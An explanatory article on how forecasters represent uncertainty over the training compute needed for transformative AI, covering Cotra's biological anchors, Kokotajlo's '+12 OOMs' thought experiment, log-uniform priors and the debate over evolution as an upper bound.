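# Representing uncertainty over the compute needed for human-level AI

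## Why do forecasts of human-level AI need a distribution over compute?

Compute-based forecasting is one way to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, then works out when a developer could buy that much. Forecasters can use past prices and budgets to project how much computation developers will be able to buy. They have no comparable data on the amount needed, because nobody has knowingly trained a human-level system, and serious estimates differ by factors of more than a trillion. They therefore describe the amount needed with a probability distribution instead of a single number, and the dates they forecast depend heavily on the distribution's shape.

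The best-known forecast of this type is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Most later models borrow the report's structure, including those that predict very different dates.

### The basic terms

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers that developers set through training. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay summary of Cotra's report, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. The network makes a guess, and a program compares it with the right answer and adjusts the numbers slightly so that similar guesses go better next time. Each attempt at a task needs more arithmetic if the network is bigger or the task takes longer.

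Researchers count this arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, measured in operations per second. A system's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. These totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 10^27 FLOP is four OOMs more than 10^23.

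A training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, for about 80,000 years. This assumes the chip achieves 40% of its peak speed, as it might in a large run. The peak is about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format usual for training. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a nonprofit institute that tracks the field. If a developer could use the whole site for this run, the run would take about three weeks.

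"Human-level AI" is a loose phrase, and most of these models instead use transformative AI (TAI) as their milestone, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra uses a narrower definition, a single trained model, many copies of which would together have an effect of that size.

In a 2022 guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI gave several reasons for basing the forecast on compute. Many of the algorithms behind modern AI were decades old before they performed competitively, which they did once researchers had more compute. The compute used in large training runs had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while measured algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Experiments had also found fairly regular returns to scale. Finally, compute is convenient to use because it has a standard unit, unlike data and algorithms.

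But algorithms improve, and a better algorithm reaches the same performance with less computation. Modellers account for this with *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP today counts as 10^27 effective FLOP in 2020 terms.

### Required compute and available compute

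Let R stand for the compute requirement: the least training computation that would produce TAI with a stated set of algorithms, which in Cotra's case are those of 2020. Let C(t) stand for the largest amount of effective compute that any developer could put into one training run by year t. TAI is affordable once the supply has reached the requirement, so

P(affordable by t) = P(R ≤ C(t)).

If the forecaster knows C(t), the right-hand side is a matter of looking up how much of the probability for R lies at or below that amount. The supply is itself a product of three things:

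C(t) = money spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year.

Some modellers keep C(t) in physical FLOP and let R fall over time as algorithms improve. This gives the same answer as long as they count the efficiency gain only once.

To illustrate the equation with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster assigns a 20% probability to R being 10^27 FLOP, 50% to 10^30, and 30% to 10^35. Suppose also that the largest feasible run is 10^26 effective FLOP today and grows by one OOM a year.

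| Years from now | Largest feasible run (effective FLOP) | Requirements within reach | P(affordable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | none | 0% |
| 1 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 20% |
| 4 | 10^30 | 10^27 and 10^30 | 70% |
| 9 | 10^35 | all three | 100% |

The probability stays flat between these years because the compute supply is growing through a range where the forecaster has placed no possible requirement. With a smooth distribution for R, the probability follows a curve instead of rising in steps.

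Replacing the three values with one would hide the one-in-five chance that TAI will be affordable within a year, which may be what a government most needs to know. The most likely value, 10^30, gives year 4. The probability-weighted average is about 3 × 10^34, because the largest value is so much larger than the other two, and the supply does not reach that level until the middle of the ninth year.

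The probability also depends on how fast the supply grows. If it grew by only half an OOM a year, the three steps would come in years 2, 8 and 18. If it stopped growing at 10^32, the probability would stay at 70% indefinitely. A forecaster who is unsure about the supply can average over the possibilities. If the fast and slow growth rates are equally likely and the growth rate is independent of R, then in year 4 the fast supply has reached 10^30 and the slow one 10^28, so the probability is the average of 70% and 20%, or 45%.

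Cotra's forecast is a much more elaborate version of the same calculation. According to Epoch AI's summary, it yields a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### Why affordable does not mean built

Those percentages are the probability that a developer could pay for the training run, not that TAI would then exist. There are reasons to expect TAI both later and sooner than the calculation implies.

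A developer needs more than compute. Karnofsky points out that someone must also hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest, set up a trial-and-error process that gives the network a huge number of attempts at the task that matters. This is easy for predicting the next word of a text but much harder for running a research project, where one attempt may last months and the result may be difficult to score. The preliminary work also takes compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that a laboratory wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long and costly run. Regulation could delay a run that a company can afford. And because TAI is defined by its effects on the world, a finished system does not qualify until people use it widely enough to produce those effects. If all this took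 two years in the invented case, the 20% chance would belong to year 3 instead of year 1.

Other considerations point towards an earlier date. Cotra's R describes one route, the training of a single very large model, which Epoch AI calls unusually brute-force. Developers might find a route that needs less compute. Karnofsky mentions combining trained networks with hand-written programs, or joining many specialised systems together. He also notes that AI well short of TAI could earn enough money, or help researchers enough, to make the decisive training run happen sooner.

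Cotra judged that the calculation overstates the chance of TAI over the next few years and understates it for the distant future. This is plausible, because unforeseen obstacles are harder to clear in a short time, and a longer period gives researchers more chance to find alternative routes. But the size of either correction is a guess, since it can't be derived from the equation. It seems best to read P(R ≤ C(t)) as the probability that one important obstacle has been removed.

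### How little anyone knows about the requirement

Cotra had no transformative AI to measure, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to count the computation that went into producing a brain. This is difficult because she had to decide what counts as the brain's training.

On the narrowest reading, training is what happens as one person grows up. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Growing up takes 32 years on this reading, or about 10^9 seconds, which gives a total of roughly 10^24 FLOP. Cotra adjusted this figure upwards, partly because human-designed machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. According to Epoch AI, her final median for this approach was about 10^28 FLOP.

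The broadest definition of the human brain's training includes all of animal evolution since the first neurons. For this definition, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestral creatures were alive at any one time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode worm. The total is about 10^41 FLOP.

Thirteen orders of magnitude separate these two figures, and the other four of Cotra's six estimates fall between them. The gap comes mostly from a disagreement about which biological process a training run resembles, so better measurement of the brain would not close it. The range also covers very different practical situations. Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days or months to attempt would cost around a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than the wealth of the world.

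### Where the largest training runs stand

In 2020, the base year for Cotra's estimates, a training run of 10^23 FLOP was close to the frontier. Epoch AI counts only 11 models from that year that used more. Since then, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI estimates a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold among the top five models.

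With that growth, the largest training runs reach about 10^27 FLOP in late 2026. A September copy of Epoch AI's overview of its data still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) gives a newer estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, over 50 million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018. Its source is a New York Times graphic based on Epoch AI's estimates.

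These numbers are estimates, since the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI grades its records by reliability. Those marked "confident" should be accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 30. A twofold difference, like the one between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, is therefore within the margin of error even for "confident" records. But even a thirtyfold error is only about one and a half OOMs, which is small compared with a range of thirteen.

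More seriously, the most capable models need not be the ones trained with the most compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that McCandlish credited many recent gains to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the total covers the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that a statement about "most" models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more. Grok 4 may be a converse example, since its developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer reports that testers did not find it markedly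 better than smaller rivals. Transformer also reports that some observers suspect its algorithms were behind.

So Cotra's estimates should be compared with effective compute, which is much less certain than physical compute. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. At that rate, it would double two or three times between 2020 and 2026, and a 10^27 FLOP training run in 2026 would amount to 4 to 8 × 10^27 effective FLOP. This is just short of the 10^28 she derived from a human lifetime, the lowest of her six estimates. If efficiency had instead doubled every year, the gain would be 64-fold and the same run would be well past that estimate. Whether developers have already passed it therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress.

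At 0.7 OOMs a year, physical compute would take about 20 years to grow from 10^27 FLOP to the highest estimate, 10^41 FLOP, and the money would clearly run out long before then. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Over 20 years, that rate would multiply the cost of a run by more than 70 billion, so a run that cost one billion dollars at the start would end up costing far more than the world economy produces in a year.

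### The main models

Several models have followed Cotra's. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a 2021 report that estimates the chance of success per unit of research effort, with compute as one measure of effort. His 2023 model of AI "takeoff" uses a distribution over the compute requirement as an input and adds the effect of AI on research and investment. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, bases its estimate on scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and the performance of language models, instead of on the brain. More recent models include GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, and the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published at the turn of 2026.

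## What exactly is the probability distribution about?

The distribution is over R, the amount of compute that developers would have needed to build human-level AI under hypothetical conditions. Cotra fixes the algorithms at those of 2020 and assumes that the developers have all the data and training environments they need, and two to five years to work out a design. She also assumes that they can buy the compute, although nobody in 2020 could have bought most of the amounts she considers.

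### How each part of the definition matters

"2020 algorithms" covers more than the programs that existed in 2020, because the years of work let researchers adapt known methods to much more compute. But it doesn't cover everything they might eventually design, as Cotra's discussion of the human genome shows. The genome holds only about 750 megabytes, and an AI with that few adjustable numbers would need far less training data than a typical neural network as powerful as a brain. Cotra doubts that researchers could design such an AI in a few years. If the definition gave them thirty years, this doubt would be weaker and the distribution would shift towards less compute.

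The choice of 2020 also affects how Cotra estimates a model's compute from the brain's, even though the brain does the same amount of computing in any year. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, she explained that human designs tend to be a couple of OOMs worse than evolution's, but that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might reduce the compute needed by one OOM. Her central estimate is therefore a model that does ten times as much computing per second as a brain. A forecaster using the same method in 1980 should have applied a larger penalty for human design, and one working in 2026 should apply a smaller one.

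Because R is the *least* compute that would work, an amount can be very likely to suffice but unlikely to be R. Cotra gives a 90% probability that the compute in her evolution-based estimate, or less, would be enough. But she gives only a 10% probability that this estimate is the best guide to the minimum, since she thinks a method that needs less compute would probably work. If R were defined instead as the compute used by the developers' first workable method, the distribution would shift upwards.

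R covers only one route to TAI, training a single large model, so Epoch AI calls the date such a model arrives a "soft upper bound" on the date of TAI. Cotra later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that her argument had been "somewhat conservative".

Cotra calls AI "transformative" if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. A less demanding milestone would need less compute. She thinks networks trained on tasks with feedback within seconds or minutes could automate over 5% of the economically valuable work people do, or make it much more efficient. A transformative model might need feedback on projects that last months or years. Her median estimates for networks of roughly brain scale run from 10^31 FLOP with the quickest feedback to 10^38 with the slowest, so a forecaster who changed the milestone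 could reasonably move the distribution by several orders of magnitude.

Forecasters may not adjust for the milestone this carefully. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same biological estimates for a somewhat different definition of TAI, and Karnofsky applies her method to AI that can automate scientific and technological progress. If two milestones get the same distribution, the distribution is too coarse to use for predicting which will come first.

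The assumption about data and environments shifts the distribution toward less compute. If developers had to generate their own data or simulate realistic workplaces, they would need compute for that too. If they could not get the data at all, no amount of compute would be enough.

### Degrees of belief about one number

R is a single unknown number, and a 50% probability that R is below 10^35 FLOP expresses how strongly the forecaster believes that it is. It does not mean that half of all attempts with that much compute would succeed. Cotra calls her distributions subjective and says that some of the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. For example, she gives an 80% probability that a network of roughly brain scale trained on very long tasks, or something that needs less compute, would work, but she can see how someone else might say one in three.

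Nobody will probably ever find out whose estimate of R was right. Developers who build TAI will use the algorithms of their own time, and they will have little reason to look for the smallest run that would have worked with 2020 algorithms. Even a successful run with 2020 algorithms would only show that R is no higher than the compute it used, and a failed run might just have been poorly designed. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a forecasting tournament whose participants predicted hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency, all of which can be measured later. The tournament produced no forecasts of R, and the analysis takes Cotra's distribution as given.

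R also may not be well defined. Taken literally, the least training compute is close to zero, because a programmer could by luck type in the right weights for a network and skip the training. At the other extreme, the methods known in 2020 include trying every possible program, which would take an absurd amount of compute. So R has to mean something like the smallest training run that competent researchers could plan and reasonably expect to work.

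This makes R depend partly on people, and it leaves open details such as how many researchers there are and whether they have two years or five. At Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress, three extra years would lower R by a factor of two or three. If efficiency tripled every year, they would lower it by a factor of 27. An ambiguity of one or two OOMs limits how precise anyone can be about R, but Cotra's distribution is still meaningful because it spans about 22 OOMs.

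### What could developers do with a trillion times more compute?

Few people have intuitions about the minimum compute needed for a machine that nobody has built. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) replaces this problem with a question that is easier to argue about. Kokotajlo asks the reader to imagine that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer 10^12 times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, and that AI research then continues for five years. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so in the imagined world DeepMind uses 10^35 FLOP. Academic projects that used 10^20 FLOP now use 10^32. Kokotajlo asks what people would build, and how likely it is that TAI would appear by the end of 2020.

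He sketches five research programmes, each with a budget of about 10^35 FLOP.

| Programme | What the developers build | How they use the compute |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A version of AlphaStar enlarged 10^7 times, to the size of a human brain | About 10^34 FLOP on learning 30,000 video games, and the rest on tasks such as predicting text, images and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | A language model with 10^17 adjustable numbers, many calls to which form "bureaucracies" that divide up tasks | About 10^34 FLOP on training, then a search that runs 50,000 bureaucracies at a time and keeps the best, for 50,000 generations |
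| Crystal Nights | A virtual world in which intelligent creatures evolve | Simulated evolution, which must be a million times as efficient as the real thing if Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is right |
| Skunkworks | Software that designs machines such as rocket engines | Simulations with a million times the usual compute, for 1,000 variants of a design over 1,000 generations |
| Neuromorph | A simulated brain based on a scan, with plausible guesses for the missing details | About 10^25 FLOP per simulated year, for 100,000 brains over 100,000 generations |

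Kokotajlo gives reasons to think some of these could work. If existing trends continue, a language model would predict text as well as a person at roughly 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP, far below the budget. For Crystal Nights, developers could start with large-brained animals and select directly for intelligence, which natural evolution did not do. For Skunkworks, he cites NASA spacecraft antennas that were designed by evolutionary search and greatly outperformed a contractor's version. He is less sure that better engineering software would transform the world.

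Kokotajlo's answer is 90%. It would be 99% if he made no allowance for other people's views or for factors he had not thought of. Cotra's figure is about 50%, because the median of her distribution is near 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo estimated her figure by measuring her graph with a ruler, and he would be surprised if the true figure were outside 45% to 55%.

The difference has a large effect on dates. Suppose someone accepts the rest of Cotra's model but answers 80%. Kokotajlo multiplies all her probabilities below 10^35 by 80/50, which turns a 30% chance of affordable TAI shortly after 2040 into a 48% chance. The median therefore moves from around 2050 to around 2040. This method is rough because it leaves a sudden drop in the distribution at 10^35.

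### Why people answer differently

The five programmes' chances of producing TAI are not independent, so having five raises the overall probability less than it would if they were. With independent chances, each programme would need only a 37% chance of success for the chance that at least one succeeded to be 90%, and an overall answer of 50% would imply about 13% for each. Kokotajlo later acknowledged that if larger models stopped improving predictably, Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail and OmegaStar might fail with it. The programmes could also share a problem that nobody has identified, in which case having five adds little.

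In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah challenged Neuromorph with the example of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Applying the same recipe to it would use about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which cost around three dollars at the time, yet as far as Shah knew, nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron because their genes can specify each neuron individually. He thought Neuromorph was the least promising of the five but still gave it more than an even chance. Neither had checked the research literature on simulated worms.

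Shah objected more broadly that people do not usually design things much better than evolution does, and that producing a brain the way evolution did would take more than 12 extra OOMs of compute. Joe Carlsmith, whose study of the brain informed Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, gave about a 65% chance that 12 extra OOMs would be enough and a 25% chance that six would be.

Even when people disagree, the exercise makes the distribution easier to discuss. It replaces a curve with one yes-or-no question, whether R is at most 10^35 FLOP. People can fill in the rest of the curve by repeating the question at other levels, and Kokotajlo suggests 10^29 and 10^41. They can also ask anyone who gives a low probability which programmes would fail and why. *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* objected that the argument matters only if developers could soon obtain that much compute. Kokotajlo replied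 that he was not assuming this. The scenario is for estimating R, and forecasters project the supply of compute separately.

However, the scenario does not exactly match Cotra's definition. Researchers with five years of access to such computers would learn from enormous experiments and probably invent better algorithms than existed in the real 2020. Skunkworks and Amp(GPT-7) also need not produce TAI as a single trained model. Both differences make TAI more likely in the scenario than under Cotra's definition, so some of the gap between 90% and 50% may come from asking different questions rather than from disagreeing about R.

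### What is the best use of the compute?

A reviewer commenting on the post drew the more general lesson that forecasters should ask what people could do with a fixed amount of compute, as well as how much compute an imagined system would need. Forecasters usually start with the imagined system, which assumes that it would be a sensible use of so much compute. Its owners might have an easier way to get the same result or be able to build something better.

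This matters because R is the minimum compute needed across every design that researchers could find. Imitating evolution, for instance, is only one design. If it would work, the compute it needs is an upper limit on R, but somebody with 10^41 FLOP could try many other things. Asking about the best use of the compute includes those alternatives in the estimate.

The same reviewer found the five examples much less convincing, because they mostly describe how developers would use the compute, with little about what the results would be. Skunkworks, for example, amounts to the claim that more compute would be useful for engineering simulations. This criticism seems right. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for the outcomes, and said he hadn't partly because he lacked time and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for very powerful AI. How convincing his 90% is therefore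 depends heavily on whether the reader shares his intuition about what such large projects would achieve.

### Applying a 2020 requirement today

To compare R with today's training runs, a forecaster has to express those runs in effective compute, which depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites Epoch AI data in which algorithmic efficiency triples each year, whereas Cotra assumed growth of about 30% a year. Tripling each year for six years multiplies efficiency by 729, so a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 would count as about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is roughly two OOMs more than under Cotra's assumption.

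There may not be a single correct conversion rate. Astral Codex Ten notes that measured algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and that nobody can measure it for producing TAI. Cotra distinguished steady efficiency gains from breakthroughs that make an infeasible task feasible. If a new algorithm can do something that a 2020 algorithm could not do with any realistic amount of compute, the improvement can't be expressed as a multiplier.

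Two models trained with the same total FLOP could have very different abilities if one used most of its compute to predict text and the other used most of it for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, on long practice tasks. Cotra's formula allows for tasks of different lengths, but it uses one effective length for the whole training run, and she recognised that real training might need a mixture.

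Compute used after training is even harder to account for. Cotra assumes that a transformative model uses about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. But since about 2024, developers have improved results by letting models do more computation on each problem. A smaller model that works for longer may match a larger one, so the training requirement depends on how much compute the model is allowed to use per task. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra did not measure this effect, but it is probably too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

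In Amp(GPT-7), training the language model takes about 10^34 FLOP, and Kokotajlo's search over bureaucracies takes roughly ten times as much, almost all of it used to run the trained model. He also counted each call to the model as a single word or word fragment. If each call used a thousand of them, the search would take hundreds of times the total compute he allowed. A forecaster could put the requirement for the same project at 10^34, 10^35 or more than 10^37 FLOP, depending on what counts as training and how long each call is.

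Differences of this size matter most for near-term forecasts. In the data that Astral Codex Ten cites, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, so each order of magnitude of ambiguity in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by about a year.

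## Why spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude?

A forecaster who has settled what R means still has to divide the probability among amounts of compute that differ by many powers of ten. The simplest method is to choose a lowest and a highest plausible value and give every order of magnitude between them the same probability, which produces a log-uniform distribution. For numerical questions that come with too little information, MacIver (2022), in *How to pick a number for any purpose*, similarly recommends setting a plausible range and using it to make a first guess to improve on.

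### The formula

If the range runs from a to b, the probability density at x is

f(x) = 1 / (x ln(b/a)) for a ≤ x ≤ b, and zero elsewhere,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The density falls as x rises, but each order of magnitude is ten times as wide as the one below it, and the two effects cancel. The probability that R lies between c and d, two values inside the range, is

P(c ≤ R ≤ d) = ln(d/c) / ln(b/a).

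This is the number of OOMs from c to d divided by the number from a to b.

Suppose the range runs from 10^23 FLOP, a large training run in 2020, to 10^43 FLOP, a rough figure for all the computation in animal evolution. (Cotra's own figure was about 10^41, but participants in the debate described below used 10^43.) The range covers 20 orders of magnitude, so an even spread gives each one 5%. The median is 10^33 FLOP, because ten of the 20 lie below it.

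If a forecaster spread the probability evenly over FLOP instead of over orders of magnitude, the top order of magnitude would get 90% of it, because 90% of the numbers up to 10^43 are larger than 10^42. The next one down would get 9%, and the one below that 0.9%.

| Compute requirement | Probability if even over OOMs | Probability if even over FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10^27 FLOP | 20% | 1 in 10^16 |
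| At most 10^33 FLOP | 50% | 1 in 10 billion |
| At most 10^42 FLOP | 95% | 10% |

A forecaster who holds the probabilities in the right-hand column is nearly sure that R is within a factor of 100 of the upper limit. That is a very strong opinion for someone who claims to know only the range.

The mean is a poor summary of the log-uniform distribution in this example because, at about 2 × 10^41 FLOP, it is eight OOMs above the median. The median is the geometric mean of the endpoints, √(ab), and *Making better estimates with scarce information* recommends geometric means for combining estimates of highly variable quantities.

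### Why the density is proportional to 1/x

The main argument for the log-uniform distribution is that a forecaster's beliefs should not depend on the unit of measurement. Two forecasters who know equally little about R might measure it in different units, one in FLOP and the other in petaFLOP/s-days. A petaFLOP/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. If neither forecaster has any reason to favour a particular amount, both should use the same formula for the density, each in their own unit.

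Call that formula p, and let k be the number of FLOP in the larger unit. An amount of y large units is ky FLOP, and a narrow interval of width dy in large units has width k dy in FLOP. The forecaster who counts in FLOP gives this interval a probability of p(ky) × k dy, and the other gives it p(y) dy. They agree only if

p(y) = k p(ky).

The same must hold for every unit, and therefore for every positive k. Setting y = 1 gives p(k) = p(1)/k, so the density is proportional to 1/x.

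This density needs finite endpoints. The area under 1/x between a and b is ln(b/a), which grows without limit as b increases or as a approaches zero, so without endpoints the total probability can't be scaled to 1. The forecaster therefore needs some knowledge of where the range begins and ends to get a usable distribution. If the unit of compute changes, the endpoints must be converted too. For example, an endpoint of 10^23 FLOP becomes about 1,160 petaFLOP/s-days.

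The argument also depends on the strong premise that the forecaster has no reason to think some amounts of compute more likely than others. Without that premise, it doesn't rule out a bell curve centred on 10^33 FLOP, because a forecaster can convert any distribution from one unit to another without contradiction. Cotra's comparisons with the brain are meant to provide reasons to favour some amounts, so anyone who finds them informative should move away from an even spread.

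### The debate about evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised Cotra's report for using biology at all. He argued that human researchers use computation so differently from evolution that the total amount evolution used is irrelevant to how much they will need. Karnofsky replied that people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, which makes evolution's total a soft upper limit. Commenters on his reply debated what an upper limit of 10^43 FLOP implies for much smaller amounts.

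In one commenter's thought experiment, every nation bans AI experiments that use more than ten times the compute of the largest current system, and then someone proves that 100 times would be enough for human-level AI. Although the ban rules out using that much, people should still expect human-level AI sooner after the proof, because ten times might also turn out to be enough with further research.

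A critic answered that the example works only because the gap is small. Programmers often find ways to make an algorithm ten times faster, but making it ten billion times faster usually requires a different class of algorithm, and then the compute needed for the old one doesn't help predict the compute needed for the new one. The critic thought that nothing would change if Cotra's report had put brute-force evolution at 10^60 FLOP instead of 10^43.

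A defender of the upper limit replied that the probabilities would change by about a factor of two. A typical order of magnitude (OOM) gets about 5% if there are 20 OOMs between current systems and the limit, and about 2.5% if there are 40. The critic then asked whether the defender would reason this way about any algorithm. If a known method needs Y times too much computation, is there really a 50% chance that a related method needs only √Y times too much?

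The defender accepted that if 10^43 FLOP would be enough to achieve something and 10^23 would not, then 10^33 is a reasonable first guess at the median. The defender would apply the same rule to the best that people could do with a week and some duct tape, or to the mass of a random object in the universe. But the rule was only a starting point for someone with no other information. On that basis, the defender thought 20% for the next four OOMs was a fine first estimate, and still better than most communities' estimates.

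The critic said it was easy to think of counterexamples. One is adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10^20, which takes about 10^20 operations if they are added one at a time but only three with the formula n(n + 1)/2. Spreading probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 1 and 10^20 operations would give only about a 2% chance that three or fewer are enough. The defender replied that a first guess can be wrong in particular cases, and that further evidence will often improve it.

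### Does evolution say anything about neural networks?

More specifically, the critic objected that simulated evolution might work with 10^43 FLOP but would be hopeless with only four orders of magnitude more compute than current systems use, so it can't justify a 20% chance of success at that level. Large neural networks might succeed with that much compute, but the critic argued that evolution's total compute is not an upper limit on what they would need, because their performance could level off below human level however large they became.

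This shows that the limit does not apply to neural networks by themselves. If simulated evolution would work, the limit still applies to R, because R is the minimum across all designs. But the limit doesn't show how to distribute the probability below it, so the critic is right that something else has to justify the even spread.

The defender justified the even spread by appealing to experience with algorithms. Finding even a very slow algorithm is often good evidence that a problem is solvable. Reductions such as from 10^40 operations to 10^30 seem routine, often between algorithms that closely resemble each other. The running time of one algorithm is also often a useful guide to that of a very different one.

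A modest improvement in an algorithm's exponent can reduce compute by this much when the input is large. If one method takes n^4 steps on an input of size n and a better one takes n^3, then with n = 10^10 the number of steps falls from 10^40 to 10^30, a reduction of ten OOMs.

But the defender was thinking mainly of traditional problems, such as those about networks of connected points, and had much less data on machine learning, where the examples are less clear-cut. Nobody in the exchange counted how often savings of different sizes occur. Even a good count for traditional problems might not apply to building a general intelligence, which has no obvious input size n. The experience supports giving some probability to every part of the range, but it is too limited to justify giving each part the same amount.

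The critic also expected that as models got larger without succeeding, further increases in size would become less likely to help. The critic thought a network with 10^16 parameters might be enough if one with 10^11 was not, but that 10^31 was much less likely to help if 10^26 was not enough. An even spread with a fixed upper limit implies that the chance of success rises instead. If the spread runs from 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP, the first five OOMs hold a quarter of the probability, but if R turned out to be above 10^38 FLOP, the last five would have to hold all of it.

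### An exception for enormous ranges

The defender did not apply the rule to every range. Suppose that 2^(2^100) FLOP would be enough for some task and 2^(2^10) would not. An even spread over orders of magnitude puts the median at about 2^(2^99), where the upper exponent is 99 out of a maximum of 100. The defender would be more inclined to guess 2^(2^50), which amounts to spreading the probability roughly evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm of FLOP.

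Doing the same between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP would have a fairly small effect. The median would fall from 10^33 to 10^31.4 FLOP, and the probability on the bottom four OOMs would rise from 20% to 26%. But with a double logarithm, the result depends on the choice of units, and independence from units was the reason for using a log-uniform distribution. If the forecaster repeats the calculation in petaFLOP/s-days and converts the answer back, the median falls to about 10^28.3 FLOP. The exception is reasonable in the defender's example, because the numbers there are so enormous that changing units makes almost no difference, but the single logarithm is easier to defend for compute requirements.

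### How much do the endpoints matter?

Moving either endpoint by five orders of magnitude moves the median by two and a half, or a factor of about 300. It also changes the probability of smaller compute requirements (last column).

| Range (FLOP) | Probability per OOM | Median (FLOP) | Probability that R is at most 10^30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^43 | 5% | 10^33 | 35% |
| 10^23 to 10^48 | 4% | 10^35.5 | 28% |
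| 10^23 to 10^38 | 6.7% | 10^30.5 | 47% |
| 10^18 to 10^43 | 4% | 10^30.5 | 48% |
| 10^28 to 10^43 | 6.7% | 10^35.5 | 13% |

The lower endpoint has the larger effect on the last column. Raising it from 10^18 to 10^28 cuts the probability from 48% to 13%, while raising the upper endpoint from 10^38 to 10^48 cuts the probability from 47% to 28%. For forecasts of the next few years, the lower endpoint therefore deserves at least as much attention as the upper one, which discussions of evolution concentrate on.

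The top of the range could be off by five orders of magnitude. Estimates based on animals' energy use put upper bounds on evolution's computation at 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's 10^41. But her figure covers only the activity of nervous systems. Simulating evolution would also require simulating an environment, and one critic thinks this could add many orders of magnitude.

The lower end of the range, 10^23 FLOP, depends mostly on when the forecaster is writing. But there is some independent reason to start near there, because Cotra's unadjusted estimate of the computation in a human upbringing is about 10^24 FLOP.

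The sharp edges are also unrealistic. Nobody should be certain that R is below 10^43 FLOP, and the commenter who proposed the thought experiment about a ban claimed only that at least 90% of the probability lies below that point. If a forecaster spreads exactly 90% evenly over the 20 OOMs and leaves 10% above them, each OOM gets 4.5% and the median rises to about 10^34. This version is better than the original, although the 10% is another judgement that doesn't follow from the rule.

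### Even over what?

An even spread over one quantity is often uneven over another, so an instruction to "treat all possibilities equally" is incomplete unless it specifies the quantity. For example, if developers increase training data in proportion to a network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), compute grows as the square of the parameter count. An even spread over orders of magnitude of parameters is then also even over orders of magnitude of compute. But an even spread over the parameter count itself would put 90% of the probability on the top two orders of magnitude of compute.

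The answer changes again if the forecaster treats the requirement as a product of two unknowns. Suppose the forecaster spreads probability evenly over ten OOMs for the number of parameters and, independently, over ten OOMs for the computation per parameter. The product still spans 20 OOMs, but most combinations fall near the middle, just as two dice add up to seven more often than to two. The forecaster could claim to have assumed only a range with either this method or an even spread over the product, but the lowest four OOMs get 8% of the probability with this method and 20% with the even spread.

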